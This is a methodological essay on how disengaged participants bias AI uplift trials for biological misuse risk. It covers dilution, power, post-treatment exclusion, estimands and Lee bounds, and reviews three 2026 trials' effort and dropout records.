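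With a strong model, participants who make little effort might do almost as well as those who try, so disengaged people would succeed more often with AI than without it. Suppose 25% of each arm is disengaged, but those with AI paste in the task, submit the reply and succeed 30% of the time. The AI arm's success rate is then 37.5%, against 15.5% without AI. This difference of 22 points, a ratio of 2.4, makes the AI look more useful than it is to people who try, even though disengagement is equally common in both arms. As models improve, this will probably become more common on written tasks. It is less likely in a laboratory, where somebody still has to do the physical work.

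A farming experiment shows how large such differences in behaviour can be. In *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014) randomly gave Tanzanian farmers either modern or traditional cowpea seed in two trials. Farmers in the ordinary trial knew which seed they had, according to *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, a post on the World Bank blog Development Impact, while those in the double-blind trial did not. Bulte and colleagues concluded that changes in farmers' effort explained the whole effect measured in the ordinary trial. Without the double-blind trial, researchers would have attributed that effect to the seed.

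Participants in uplift trials nearly always know whether they have a chatbot. *Faculty-supervised AI-supported BOPPPS-CBL and performance on a simulated neurological-emergency assessment*, a randomised study of medical interns, acknowledges that knowing they were getting a new AI-supported course could have changed the interns' effort and preparation time. The study did not measure their expectations, and it therefore interprets its result as the effect of being assigned to the whole package, not of the AI's feedback alone. A trial can make expectations more similar by giving the other arm an older chatbot and telling nobody which version they have, but it then measures the gain over the older chatbot rather than over the internet alone.

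### Evidence from education and psychology

Education researchers encountered this problem when they used low-stakes tests to judge whether courses worked. In *Examinee Noneffort and the Validity of Program Assessment Results*, Wise and DeMars (2010) examined three common designs for assessing educational programmes and found that a modest amount of rapid guessing had a pronounced effect on the results of each. Removing the students who guessed too often reduced the distortion, and Wise and DeMars recommended doing so routinely.

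Disengaged participants can hide a difference between treatments. *Random Responding from Participants is a Threat to the Validity* (Osborne and Blanchard, 2011) reanalysed data from an educational intervention and identified participants who seemed to answer at random. These participants scored much lower than the others and did not improve between the first test and the last. The expected differences between teaching methods appeared, and were statistically significant, only when these participants were excluded.

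The dilution formula predicts this result, but there is another possible explanation. A student who tried and learned nothing may also guess on the final test. Removing students whose answers look random could therefore remove some who tried but didn't learn, which would make the teaching look more effective than it was. The result is a good reason to look for disengagement, but weaker evidence that the corrected estimate was right.

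Larger studies of schools have found smaller distortions. *Using Assessment Metadata to Quantify the Impact of Test Disengagement* (Kuhfeld and Soland, 2019) followed 22,055 pupils in one US state from fourth to eighth grade. It estimated how much each of 343 elementary schools contributed to pupils' growth in reading, first with ordinary scores and then with effort-moderated scores, which ignore rapid guesses. The correlations between the two sets of estimates were about 0.99. Excluding disengaged pupils changed the estimates more, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98.

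Knowing that two groups differ in effort isn't enough to tell how much of the gap between their scores effort explains. Pupils guess more in the autumn than in the spring, so effort seemed a plausible explanation for "summer learning loss", the drop in scores between spring and autumn. In the same data, reading scores fell by 1.68 points over the summer after fourth grade. Effort-moderated scoring reduced the fall to 1.47, a change small enough to be chance. *Testing an Explanation for Summer Learning Loss* (2023) also found no evidence that seasonal differences in effort were a main cause. By contrast, when DeMars compared the first and fourth weeks of university testing, effort accounted for at least part of the fall in scores.

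The effect can still be large for a group with unusually high disengagement. Kuhfeld and Soland describe a study by Setzer and colleagues that ranked 84 colleges by their students' test scores. When the study removed students who guessed on at least a tenth of the questions, one college with a lot of guessing rose from 58th to 17th. Only four others rose by five places or more. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because students who guess a lot tend to be weaker, and removing weaker students raises a college's average. Among Kuhfeld and Soland's eighth-graders, the students this filter would remove scored about 14 points lower than the rest even after effort-moderated scoring, roughly twice what a typical fourth-grader gains between autumn and spring.

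Much less evidence comes from experiments that measured guessing separately in each arm. *E-Gotsky* (2019) compared school pupils using software that adapted the order of exercises to each pupil with others who followed a standard sequence. The adaptive group made 25% fewer rapid guesses, which suggests that a helpful tool can change how much people try, as assumed in the third row of the table. However, judging by their scores, the groups may have differed from the start. The guesses were also made during the exercises, so they don't measure effort on the final quiz.

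Disengagement probably distorts uplift trials more than results from school tests suggest. A pupil who guesses on four questions out of 40 loses a few points at most. An uplift trial often has a single outcome that takes hours or weeks to reach, so someone who gives up halfway usually fails outright. Uplift trials are also far smaller than school assessments, so a handful of people giving up in one arm can change the result.

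### What a null result can show

AI developers may cite a trial that found no significant difference as evidence that a model does not help people do harm. Disengagement can undermine this argument by shrinking the average effect, lowering the trial's power, or biasing the comparison between the arms. In a small trial, the loss of power is the most immediate problem. A trial with 82 people per arm, planned on the assumption that everyone tries, would have a 20% chance of missing a true doubling of the success rate. If the AI still doubles the success rate among those who try, but a quarter of each arm disengages, that chance rises to about 37%. If 35% of the AI arm and 15% of the other arm disengage, it rises to about 70%.

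*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to be clear about what an uplift study does and does not have the power to detect. A power calculation that assumes full effort does not meet this standard if many participants gave up. Before the trial, researchers can repeat the calculation with plausible rates of disengagement and recruit more people.

Recruiting more people restores power but does not remove bias. In the trial in the last row of the table, with 82 people per arm, a typical result would be 14 successes without AI and 22 with it, a difference of about 10 points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 22. This result is not significant, but the interval still includes the true effect of 20 points. With 1,000 people per arm, the interval would run from about 6 to 13 points, so the trial would detect an effect but would seem to rule out one as large as 20 points.

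Shrinkage and bias are therefore the more serious problems when a developer claims that an effect is below some limit, because a precise estimate of the wrong quantity looks convincing. If participants in the internet-only arm gave up more often, this usually makes the AI look better, so a null result is more reassuring. A null result is least reassuring when participants in the AI arm made little effort.

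### Whose effort a trial should represent

All of these calculations treat the engaged participants' result as the correct one, but this is debatable because real people who set out to cause harm may also get bored, discouraged or distracted. If a quarter of them would give up with or without AI, then 15.5% and 30.5% are the right success rates for that population, and correcting them to 20% and 40% would exaggerate the danger. The results of a trial that pays large prizes to keep everyone working would then apply to people more determined than most real misusers.

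The objection is right that full effort is not always the target, but a trial's own rate of disengagement is not necessarily the right one either. Participants give up because the fee is small or the sessions are dull, so their rate of giving up would match that of people with a real motive only by coincidence. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest paying participants to emulate the motivation of a malicious actor. They also expect most such studies to recruit college students, who they say are already likely to be highly motivated. That may be true of students who volunteer for laboratory work, but many students put little effort into compulsory tests, so participants' motivation is worth measuring.

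Someone who abandons a plan in the first week is unlikely to cause much harm with or without AI. Most of the harm would come from people who persist, and for them the relevant change is from 20% to 40%, however many others drop out.

AI could also change how many people persist, and a trial that secures full effort from everyone would not measure this. Suppose 75% of would-be misusers give up without AI, and the success rates are the same as before. Overall, 6.5% succeed. If AI helps only those who persist anyway, the rate rises to 11.5%, a gain of 5 points. If AI also reduces the share who give up to 50%, the rate rises to 21%, a gain of 14.5 points. For people with weak motivation, AI's effect on persistence could matter more than its effect on what they can do when they try.

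If participants in the internet-only arm gave up because they lacked the AI, the unequal disengagement in the table is part of the effect of access rather than an error. The comparison then correctly estimates the effect of access for people like the participants under the trial's conditions. It is biased only as an estimate of what AI adds for someone who would have kept working with or without it.

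Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting the overall success rates and how many participants gave up in each arm and why. Readers can then apply the formula with their own assumptions about how persistent misusers are. They will also need estimates of how engaged participants perform, which take care to obtain because the AI may keep weaker participants going who would otherwise have given up.

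Which people the estimate should represent depends on the claim. An estimate of how many extra attacks a model might cause needs a realistic mix of determined and half-hearted people. A claim that the model gives no meaningful help to anyone has to hold for the most persistent users, so a null result from volunteers who gave up early provides very little support for it.

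## Adjusting a randomised trial for disengagement

Dropping disengaged participants is riskier in a randomised trial than in an ordinary test, because researchers can observe effort only after assigning participants to an arm, and by then the AI may have changed that effort. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable at the start, but the participants still trying in the fourth week may differ between the arms in ways that nobody measured.

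### What goes wrong when researchers drop people

Suppose a trial has 100 people in an AI arm and 100 in an internet-only arm. Half of each arm are strong participants, and half are weak. If they keep working, the strong ones succeed 40% of the time and the weak ones 10%. The AI doesn't improve anyone's work, but nobody who has it gives up, so 25 people in that arm succeed. In the internet-only arm, 30 of the weak participants give up and fail, so only 22 people succeed. Access to the AI has raised the success rate by 3 percentage points. But if the researchers drop the 30 people who gave up, the internet-only arm has 22 successes among 70 people, or 31%, and the AI seems to lower the success rate by 6 points.

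Dropping disengaged participants can bias the comparison even when each arm loses the same number. Suppose each arm has 100 people. In the arm without AI, 20 weak participants give up because the work is too hard. In the arm with AI, 20 strong participants stop trying because they trust its first reply. Of the 80 people left in each arm after these are dropped, 29% succeed without AI and 21% with it, although the AI made no difference to anyone who kept working.

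Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found this pattern in real data. They repeated a survey experiment in which people read about how well nuclear and conventional weapons would destroy a terrorist laboratory, then answered a question about what they had read. In two of the groups, 6.4% and 7.5% of people answered incorrectly, a negligible difference. But women made up 25% of those who answered incorrectly in one group and 64% in the other. Dropping everyone who answered incorrectly would have removed different kinds of people from each group.

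The resulting error can reverse a finding. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed 1,234 online participants a short biography of a Colorado judge. For a random half, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Yet among people who saw her politics as close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The mention of Trump had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her in that half were more conservative than those who felt close to her in the other half.

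Montgomery and colleagues also reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. Nearly half adjusted for something that the treatment could have changed, and about a quarter dropped participants based on something it could have changed. Checking that the remaining groups look alike does not solve the problem, because they may still differ in unrecorded ways.

### Deciding what to estimate

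Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by deciding in advance which effect they want to estimate. Under ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug trials, researchers should define an estimand, the exact quantity the trial will estimate, before they design the trial. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* lists the usual five parts of an estimand: the population, the treatments being compared, the outcome, the way of summarising the difference, and the handling of "intercurrent events", which are events during the trial that affect what an outcome means or whether it exists. In an uplift trial, giving up is an intercurrent event. ICH describes five ways to handle such events, each of which answers a different question.

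| ICH's name for the strategy | The question in an uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much does access to the AI change success, whatever people go on to do? |
| Composite variable | How much does it change success if giving up counts as failure? |
| Hypothetical | How much would it change success if nobody gave up? |
| While on treatment | How much does it change people's progress up to the point where they stop? |
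| Principal stratum | How much does it help people who would keep trying in either arm? |

On a task that people either complete or fail, the treatment-policy and composite strategies give almost the same answer, because people who give up hardly ever succeed. The hypothetical question is vague until the researchers say why nobody gives up, because a large prize, a shorter task and a cause the participants believed in could each have a different effect on how people use the AI. For a trial about determined misusers, the principal-stratum question is probably the closest of the five, although people who persist for a modest fee may not resemble people who persist out of malice.

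ICH also warns that including everyone is not always the cautious choice. In a trial meant to show that two treatments are equally good, people who stop taking them make the arms look more alike. A developer who wants to show that a model gives no meaningful help faces a similar problem, because the intention-to-treat result, which compares everyone as assigned, may understate how much the model helps.

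The traditional alternative is a per-protocol analysis, which compares only the participants who followed the protocol closely enough. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* distinguishes the effect of following the protocol, which is reasonable to ask about, from the usual method of estimating it. That method excludes everyone who did not follow the protocol and is known to be biased.

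### Before assignment

No participant has access to the AI before assignment, so researchers can exclude people based on effort measured at that stage without making the arms less comparable. Aronow and colleagues point out that the result then applies to a narrower population.

A direct way to do this is a run-in, a paid period of similar work that everyone does before assignment. Drug trials sometimes use one to find patients who can tolerate a medicine. For a month-long laboratory study, the run-in might be two half-days of repetitive practice, followed by a form to return. Only people who attended both sessions and returned the form would continue.

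In the earlier example, the AI doubles engaged participants' success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of each arm disengages. Suppose a run-in with 100 recruits would remove 15 of the 25 who would later disengage and, by mistake, 5 of the other 75. Of the 80 who remain, 10 (12.5%) would disengage. The expected difference between the arms rises from 15 to 17.5 points, and the number of people needed in each arm for 80% power falls from 123 to 99. The researchers would still have to recruit about 248 people, almost the same as the 246 they would need without a run-in. The run-in therefore saves money only if it costs much less than the main task, for example if it takes two half-days and the main task takes a month in a laboratory.

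Like a pretest, a short run-in misses people who lose interest later. Some participants may also try hard during the run-in to get into the better-paid main study and then make less effort. The other measures of effort are therefore worth keeping even after a careful run-in.

Researchers who don't want to exclude anyone can still use the early measure by randomising separately within the high-effort and low-effort groups, which stops one arm from getting most of the unmotivated people by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising within such groups, in balanced blocks, when a trial has fewer than 500 people. It also recommends measuring motivation and performance on a task beforehand and adjusting the final comparison for the performance score. Adjusting for a baseline score that has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome removes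 about 16% of the random variation, which improves precision roughly as much as a 19% larger sample would.

Researchers can also report the AI's effect separately for people whose early effort was high. This is the safest way to study motivated participants, because it compares groups formed before anyone had the AI. However, showing that the effect differs between the high-effort and low-effort groups takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect, according to the guidelines.

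Measuring effort first may change how people respond to the treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this risk for questions asked before treatment. For example, someone who has just answered ten questions about perseverance may persist longer than usual. Holding the early session a week or more before the main task should reduce this risk, and participants are probably less likely to guess what is being measured from a sample of real work than from a questionnaire.

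It also helps to assign people as late as possible and to tell them their arm only when they sit down to start. Anyone who never turns up cannot have been reacting to the assignment, so researchers can safely exclude them. Kahan, White and colleagues (2023), in *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator*, describe a trial that compared two ways of deciding how much fluid to give patients during emergency abdominal surgery. Some operations were cancelled after assignment, but the surgeons usually did not know a patient's group when they cancelled, so excluding these patients should not bias the result. By contrast, excluding people who attended no sessions would be unsafe in a weight-loss trial that compared group meetings with nurse appointments. Those participants knew which they had been offered, and some may have stayed away because of it.

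### Keeping everyone in the main result

Once participants know their arm, only the intention-to-treat comparison relies solely on random assignment for its validity. The AI evaluation guidelines make it the primary analysis, with other estimates as checks. However, it estimates the effect of access only for people as motivated as the participants were.

To compare the groups in a trial, researchers need a result for every participant, including those who gave up. If the task is to produce a working sample in a supervised laboratory, anyone who walked out has failed. But if participants write a plan at home, someone who sent nothing may have stopped on the first day, or may have finished the plan and lost interest in the study. Researchers can ask these participants for whatever they have written and grade it with the other plans.

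Montgomery and colleagues describe a method that replaces any results still missing with the most extreme values possible. Suppose each arm has 100 people and 10 missing results, with 15 known successes in the internet-only arm and 30 in the AI arm. If everyone missing from the internet-only arm succeeded and everyone missing from the AI arm failed, the difference would be 5 percentage points. In the opposite case, it would be 25. Missing just a tenth of the results leaves the answer very uncertain, so it may be worth paying people to submit unfinished work.

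The AI guidelines suggest dealing with differences in effort by logging how long people work and reporting results with and without "time controls". This needs caution because the AI can change how long people work, so a comparison that adjusts for time has the same flaw as Montgomery's comparison of people who felt close to the judge. If the AI saves two hours, comparing people who took equally long means comparing slower workers in the AI arm with quicker workers in the control arm. The logs are still useful for describing what happened.

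### The effect on people who would keep trying

Statisticians use principal stratification to define a group of engaged people that is the same in both arms. They classify each person by whether that person would engage under each assignment, including the one not received.

| Group | Would try without AI | Would try with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tries in either arm | Yes | Yes |
| Tries only with AI | No | Yes |
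| Tries only without AI | Yes | No |
| Tries in neither arm | No | No |

Random assignment spreads all four groups evenly across the arms, on average. Comparing people who would try in either arm would therefore give a fair estimate of the AI's effect on them, but researchers can't identify these people because they see each person in only one arm. An engaged participant in the AI arm might have given up without the AI. Dropping disengaged people leaves the "tries in either arm" group in both arms, but it also leaves the "tries only with AI" group in the AI arm and the "tries only without AI" group in the other.

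There is a simple estimate for people who would try in either arm, which rests on two conditions. One is that the same people would disengage in either arm, so that the two middle groups in the table are empty. The other is that access to the AI does not change the results of those who disengage. If both hold, all of the difference between the arms comes from engaged people, and

effect on engaged participants = intention-to-treat difference ÷ engaged share

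In the trial with success rates of 15.5% and 30.5% and a quarter of each arm disengaged, dividing the observed difference by the engaged share reverses the dilution that disengaged people cause. This gives 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20, the true gain of 20 points.

Dividing the estimate does not add evidence. With 123 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 15 points runs from about 5 to 25, and dividing by 0.75 widens it to about 6 to 34. Dividing will not make a non-significant result statistically significant. But it raises the top of the interval, which matters if a developer wants to claim the effect is below some limit.

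If the same people would disengage in either arm, dropping them also gives the right answer, even if the AI changes their results. But division requires only the share of engaged people, so researchers don't have to identify them individually. Finishing in 18 minutes may be a clear sign of disengagement in the internet-only arm and mean nothing in the AI arm. Under the first condition, the share is the same in both arms, apart from chance, so researchers can measure it in the arm where the sign works. Errors in the share also have a fairly small effect on the estimate. If the true share were anywhere from 70% to 80%, the result would stay between 19 and 21 points.

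It is much less reliable when the conditions fail. The table shows three versions of this trial, with effects in percentage points. In each, engaged people succeed 20% of the time without AI and 40% with it.

| What happens | Intention-to-treat difference | Divided by the engaged share | Disengaged people dropped | Effect on people who would try in either arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 25% disengage in either arm | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
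| The same, but those with AI paste in its reply and succeed 30% of the time | 22 | 29 | 20 | 20 |
| 35% disengage without AI and 15% with it | 20.6 | 27 | 20 | Unknown |

The second row is most likely to apply to written tasks. Aronow and colleagues advise caution about this type of estimate because a treatment may affect even people who failed the check. If the two adjusted figures differ by much more than chance would explain, at least one condition has failed.

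Researchers use the same division to estimate the complier average causal effect, which is the effect of a treatment on people who use it when assigned to it and not otherwise. The AI guidelines recommend this estimate as a check in case some people with access never use the chatbot, or some without access use one secretly. It doesn't account for effort, because a diligent participant may ignore the chatbot and a lazy one may rely on it completely. A trial may therefore need both this estimate and one that adjusts for effort.

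### Bounds for unequal disengagement

When one arm has more disengaged people than the other, as in the last row of the table, the first condition must be false unless the difference is due to chance. Researchers can then calculate the highest and lowest effects that fit the data. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) developed the usual method to study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme chose at random whom to admit, but only people with jobs have wages, and the training affected who had a job. Researchers face the same problem when they can see what the AI does only for people who kept trying.

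His method assumes monotonicity, meaning that the treatment can push people in only one direction. Here this means that the AI may keep some people trying but never causes anyone to stop, so the "tries only without AI" group is empty.

Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 65 are engaged without AI and 85 with it. Under monotonicity, the 65 would all have tried in either arm. The 85 consist of 65 such people and another 20 who tried only because they had the AI. These 20 are 23.5% of the engaged people in the AI arm, but nobody knows which ones they are. Engaged people succeed 20% of the time without AI (13 out of 65) and 40% with it (34 out of 85). Two extreme cases give the bounds:

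- If all 20 succeeded, the other 65 had 14 successes, or 21.5%. The effect is then 1.5 points.
- If all 20 failed, the other 65 had all 34 successes, or 52.3%. The effect is then about 32 points.

The effect on people who would try in either arm therefore lies between about 1.5 and 32 points. With only 100 people per arm, sampling error would easily bring the lower bound below zero. Reporting this range is still more honest than reporting only the figure of 20 that comes from dropping the disengaged.

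The width of the bounds depends mainly on the difference in engagement between the arms, not on how many people disengaged. Wages were missing for 54% of Lee's sample at week 90, yet he could bound the effect between 4.2% and 4.3% because almost the same share of each group was employed. If equal shares of the two arms engage and monotonicity holds, the engaged people in each arm are comparable and no trimming is needed.

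If the AI arm has more disengaged people, researchers trim the other arm instead. With 85 engaged people without AI, 65 with it and the same success rates, the bounds are about 14 and 40 points. The intention-to-treat difference in that trial is only 9 points, but the bounds are a reason not to read it as evidence of a small effect. However, they are valid only if the AI never kept anyone engaged who would have disengaged without it, which is hard to believe because online workers with GPT-5 skipped fewer problems while they had it.

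Monotonicity is doubtful in the other direction too. A chatbot could encourage a struggling novice to try harder and an able participant to make less effort. The AI guidelines also list "compensatory rivalry", in which people without AI work harder to prove they can match those who have it. Some of them might have tried less with a chatbot. Lee describes the assumption as fundamentally untestable, but offers a limited check for trials with equal engaged shares. If the engaged people in the two arms differ in age, sex or earlier scores by more than chance would explain, monotonicity has failed. The nuclear weapons experiment would probably have failed this check, given how differently men and women failed its question in groups with similar failure rates.

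Without monotonicity, we can be sure only that at least 50 in every 100 people would try regardless of which arm they were in, since 35 disengage without AI and at most another 15 would disengage with it. The worst cases then give a range from −26 to 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. Aronow and colleagues similarly found that bounds without this assumption were not very informative in their data.

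Baseline measures can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose a pretest divides each arm into 50 strong and 50 weak participants. Among the strong, 45 are engaged in each arm. Among the weak, 20 are engaged without AI and 40 with it, so the 20 extra engaged participants must all be weak. If the 34 successes with AI came from 28 strong and 6 weak participants, at most 6 of those 20 can have succeeded. This raises the lower bound from 1.5 to 23 points and leaves the upper bound at 32.

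*Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) develops this idea for studies with many baseline measures. Its method requires monotonicity only among people with the same baseline characteristics, so the AI could encourage weak participants and discourage strong ones. Semenova shows that Lee's original assumption fails in the Job Corps data, for which he devised his method. Another version of the paper, *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020), reports that the improved bounds narrow the Job Corps estimate almost to a single value.

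### Who decides that someone was disengaged

Researchers sometimes have to judge whether a participant was disengaged. She might have missed three sessions through illness, or submitted half a page that could be either a token effort or the best she could do. A researcher who hopes to show a large effect may find it easier to call her disengaged if he knows that she was in the AI arm and failed.

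The AI guidelines therefore recommend writing the exclusion rules in advance and giving unclear cases to reviewers who do not know the participant's arm. The reviewers should not see the result either. Because a chat log reveals the arm and a polished draft may too, they could work from attendance records, returned forms and stated reasons for leaving, after a colleague has removed any mention of the AI. Two reviewers can judge each case separately, so that the team can report how often they agreed.

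Blind review and registering the rules beforehand both stop researchers from choosing exclusions that favour a result, but neither prevents the AI from changing who disengages. In the opening example, blind reviewers following a registered rule would still have removed the 30 weak participants from the internet-only arm. The reviewers' decisions are best used to estimate the share of engaged participants in each arm and calculate bounds, not to remove people from the main comparison.

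### A short analysis plan

A trial team could register a plan like this before recruiting anyone:

1. List the signs of disengagement, with a reason to expect that each means the same in both arms. Missed sessions and unreturned forms are better candidates than speed.
2. Use a pilot to set a cut-off for each sign, plus a stricter and a looser one. In a trial with 12 sessions, these might be two, three and four missed sessions.
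3. State how to score people who stop, and how to treat missing results.
4. Make the intention-to-treat comparison primary, and name the baseline measures that it will adjust for.
5. At all three cut-offs, calculate the engaged-participant estimate and the bounds, stating the assumptions behind each. Do this even if engagement does not differ significantly between the arms. With 100 people per arm, shares of 80% and 70% would not differ significantly (p = 0.10), but could still distort the result.
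6. Have reviewers who know neither arm nor outcome settle unclear cases before anyone compares the arms.
7. Report how many people in each arm showed each sign, when they did so and why they left. ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a summary of the drug-trial guideline, lists the number and timing of such events in each group among the things to report.
8. Publish every planned result, whichever way it points, and label any analysis that the team thought of later as exploratory.

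## What published AI uplift trials recorded about effort

Three trials from February 2026 give enough detail about pay, attendance and dropouts to judge how far disengagement could have changed their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helped novices answer hard written and coding questions about biology. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, measured how AI affects the speed of experienced software developers.

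| Trial | Pay | Signs of effort recorded | Missing from the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Hourly, plus a completion bonus | Attendance, AI and web use, self-rated effort, progress on each task | Nobody from the main result, 25 people from a second analysis |
| Zhang and colleagues | $28 or $50 an hour, no performance bonus | Best guess and confidence every 30 minutes, notes, time spent | Whatever people would have achieved after choosing to stop |
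| METR | $50 an hour, down from $150 | Surveys, unfinished tasks | Developers who declined to join, tasks they withheld or did not finish |

### Attendance and effort over eight weeks

Researchers at Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The main outcome was success on three of the tasks, which together model the production of a virus. Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded.

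Hong and colleagues counted a participant as engaged if the records showed at least one interaction with the assigned tools during the whole study. A single web search or attendance at a training event was enough. This definition can identify people who never took up what the trial offered, such as two members of the AI arm who withdrew within 48 hours without using the tools. But someone who searched the web on the first day and did nothing for the next eight weeks would still count as engaged.

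Attendance was a stricter test, requiring a participant to be in the laboratory for at least 90% of a session. The per-protocol set, used for the second analysis, included participants who were engaged and either attended at least 35 sessions or succeeded at all five tasks. Three independent reviewers, who did not know which arm each participant was in, decided who qualified and accepted 64 people from each arm.

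The participants came to 37 sessions on average over two months. This high attendance is only weak evidence that they worked hard, because the trial paid them by the hour. They also received a bonus for completing the protocol, which probably means finishing the study rather than succeeding at the tasks.

The per-protocol set included anyone who succeeded at all five tasks, which is a weakness because inclusion then depends partly on the outcome. If two people each attend 30 sessions and only one succeeds at all five tasks, that person is kept and the other is excluded, which raises the success rate. If AI helped more people to finish early, the rule would favour the AI arm. It seems to have made no difference here, since Hong and colleagues report that all 128 people in the set attended at least 35 sessions.

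The choice of set mattered most for the cell culture task.

| Group | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Difference (points) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol set | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 | 0.025 |
| People removed | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | | |

The exclusions removed 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other, including two from each arm who had succeeded. Both success rates rose, and the difference between them grew by about as much as simple dilution would predict. Dividing the 13.6-point difference for all participants by the 84% who remained gives about 16 points, close to the 17.2 in the table. The ratio of the two rates rose only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.28.

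The P value was above the usual 0.05 threshold for all participants and below it for the per-protocol set, but this difference matters little. One more success in the AI arm would have lowered the P value for all participants to about 0.04. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05 for the per-protocol set. Hong and colleagues tested four separate tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. In either analysis, AI probably helped with cell culture, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

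Even when two arms exclude the same number of people, the people excluded may differ. By a rough calculation from the published averages, those removed from the AI arm averaged about 7 points on the trial's 30-point scale of prior biology experience, and those removed from the other arm averaged about 5. With roughly ten people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. It probably matters little, because prior experience did not predict success at cell culture.

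### Were the people who attended trying?

Progress on the tasks gives a minimum for how many people tried, because growing healthy cells takes deliberate effort. In the per-protocol set, 55 of the 64 people with AI reached an intermediate milestone in cell culture, compared with 47 of the 64 without it. Therefore, at most 14% of the people with AI and 27% of those without it were disengaged from the task throughout. The real shares are probably lower, because some people will have tried and failed.

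Most of the gap between the arms had appeared by the milestone, when the AI arm was already 8 people ahead. It finished with 11 more successes in this set. Perhaps the AI gave people the information they needed to start. It may also have kept some of them from giving up, as happened with the online workers who skipped fewer fraction problems while they had GPT-5. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI were more likely to start tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Either better information or greater persistence would produce that pattern.

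Participants also rated their effort with the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Between the first and last weeks, the average rating fell from 5.7 to 5.4 in the arm without AI and from 5.7 to 5.1 in the arm with it. The difference between the arms is small compared with the standard deviation of about 2 within each arm. People filled in the questionnaire only for tasks they reported working on that day, so someone who did nothing gave no rating. A lower rating with AI may also just mean that the work was easier.

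Responses to the same questionnaire are some evidence against widespread resentment in the internet-only arm. By the last week, people in that arm had become more convinced that AI would have helped them, but their frustration had fallen from 5.1 to 4.5. Frustration in the AI arm fell to 4.1. Widespread resentment would be expected to produce a bigger gap between the arms.

Participants' total use of the AI over the study ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Two in five never uploaded an image. People who used the AI more did not clearly do better at cell culture. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, but with a wide 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73. Light use is a poor sign of disengagement, because participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a diligent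 participant might have watched demonstrations and asked the chatbot very little.

None of this suggests that disengagement explains the null result on the main outcome. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people without AI would complete the three tasks. For disengagement alone to reduce that to 6.6%, about 65% of the arm would have had to give up. But about 65% of the arm reached the cell culture milestone. Some of them may have given up later, on the harder tasks, but it seems more likely that most of the shortfall occurred because, as the researchers suggest, the work was harder than their pilots had indicated.

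Because success rates were low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a later analysis, which estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high in the AI arm as in the other arm, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They treat 2.62 as a likely upper limit on the effect. Equal disengagement in the two arms would hardly change the ratio. If participants had tried less in the AI arm, the true upper limit would be higher. Participants' attendance and self-ratings give little sign of this, but neither can show whether someone had stopped checking the chatbot's advice.

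### A fourfold effect with no reward for success

Zhang and colleagues, at the company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities, found a much larger effect on questions that people could answer at a computer. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5, although the researchers describe the odds ratio as 4.16 times greater accuracy.

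In the trial, ten people without scientific training answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, for $28 an hour. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds, and each typically did one long coding or planning task in a single condition, for $50 an hour. Nobody earned more for a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave the staff who did the written tasks little reason to cheat, which is true, but it also gave them little financial incentive to persist with a hard question.

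Participants entered their best guess and their confidence every half hour. They could stop when time ran out, or earlier if they judged they had made no substantive progress since the last checkpoint. Someone without AI may spend half an hour reading search results about virology and make no progress, while someone with AI always has another reply to follow up. This stopping rule could therefore end more attempts early in the control condition, which would make AI look more useful than it is to a determined person.

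To estimate how much low effort could matter, suppose that everyone with AI tried, but people without AI gave up on some of their attempts. Suppose also that those attempts scored zero, but would otherwise have scored as well as the same people's other attempts.

| Control attempts given up | Control accuracy with full effort | Odds ratio with full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 25% | 6.7% | 3.1 |
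| 50% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 72% | 18% | 1.0 |

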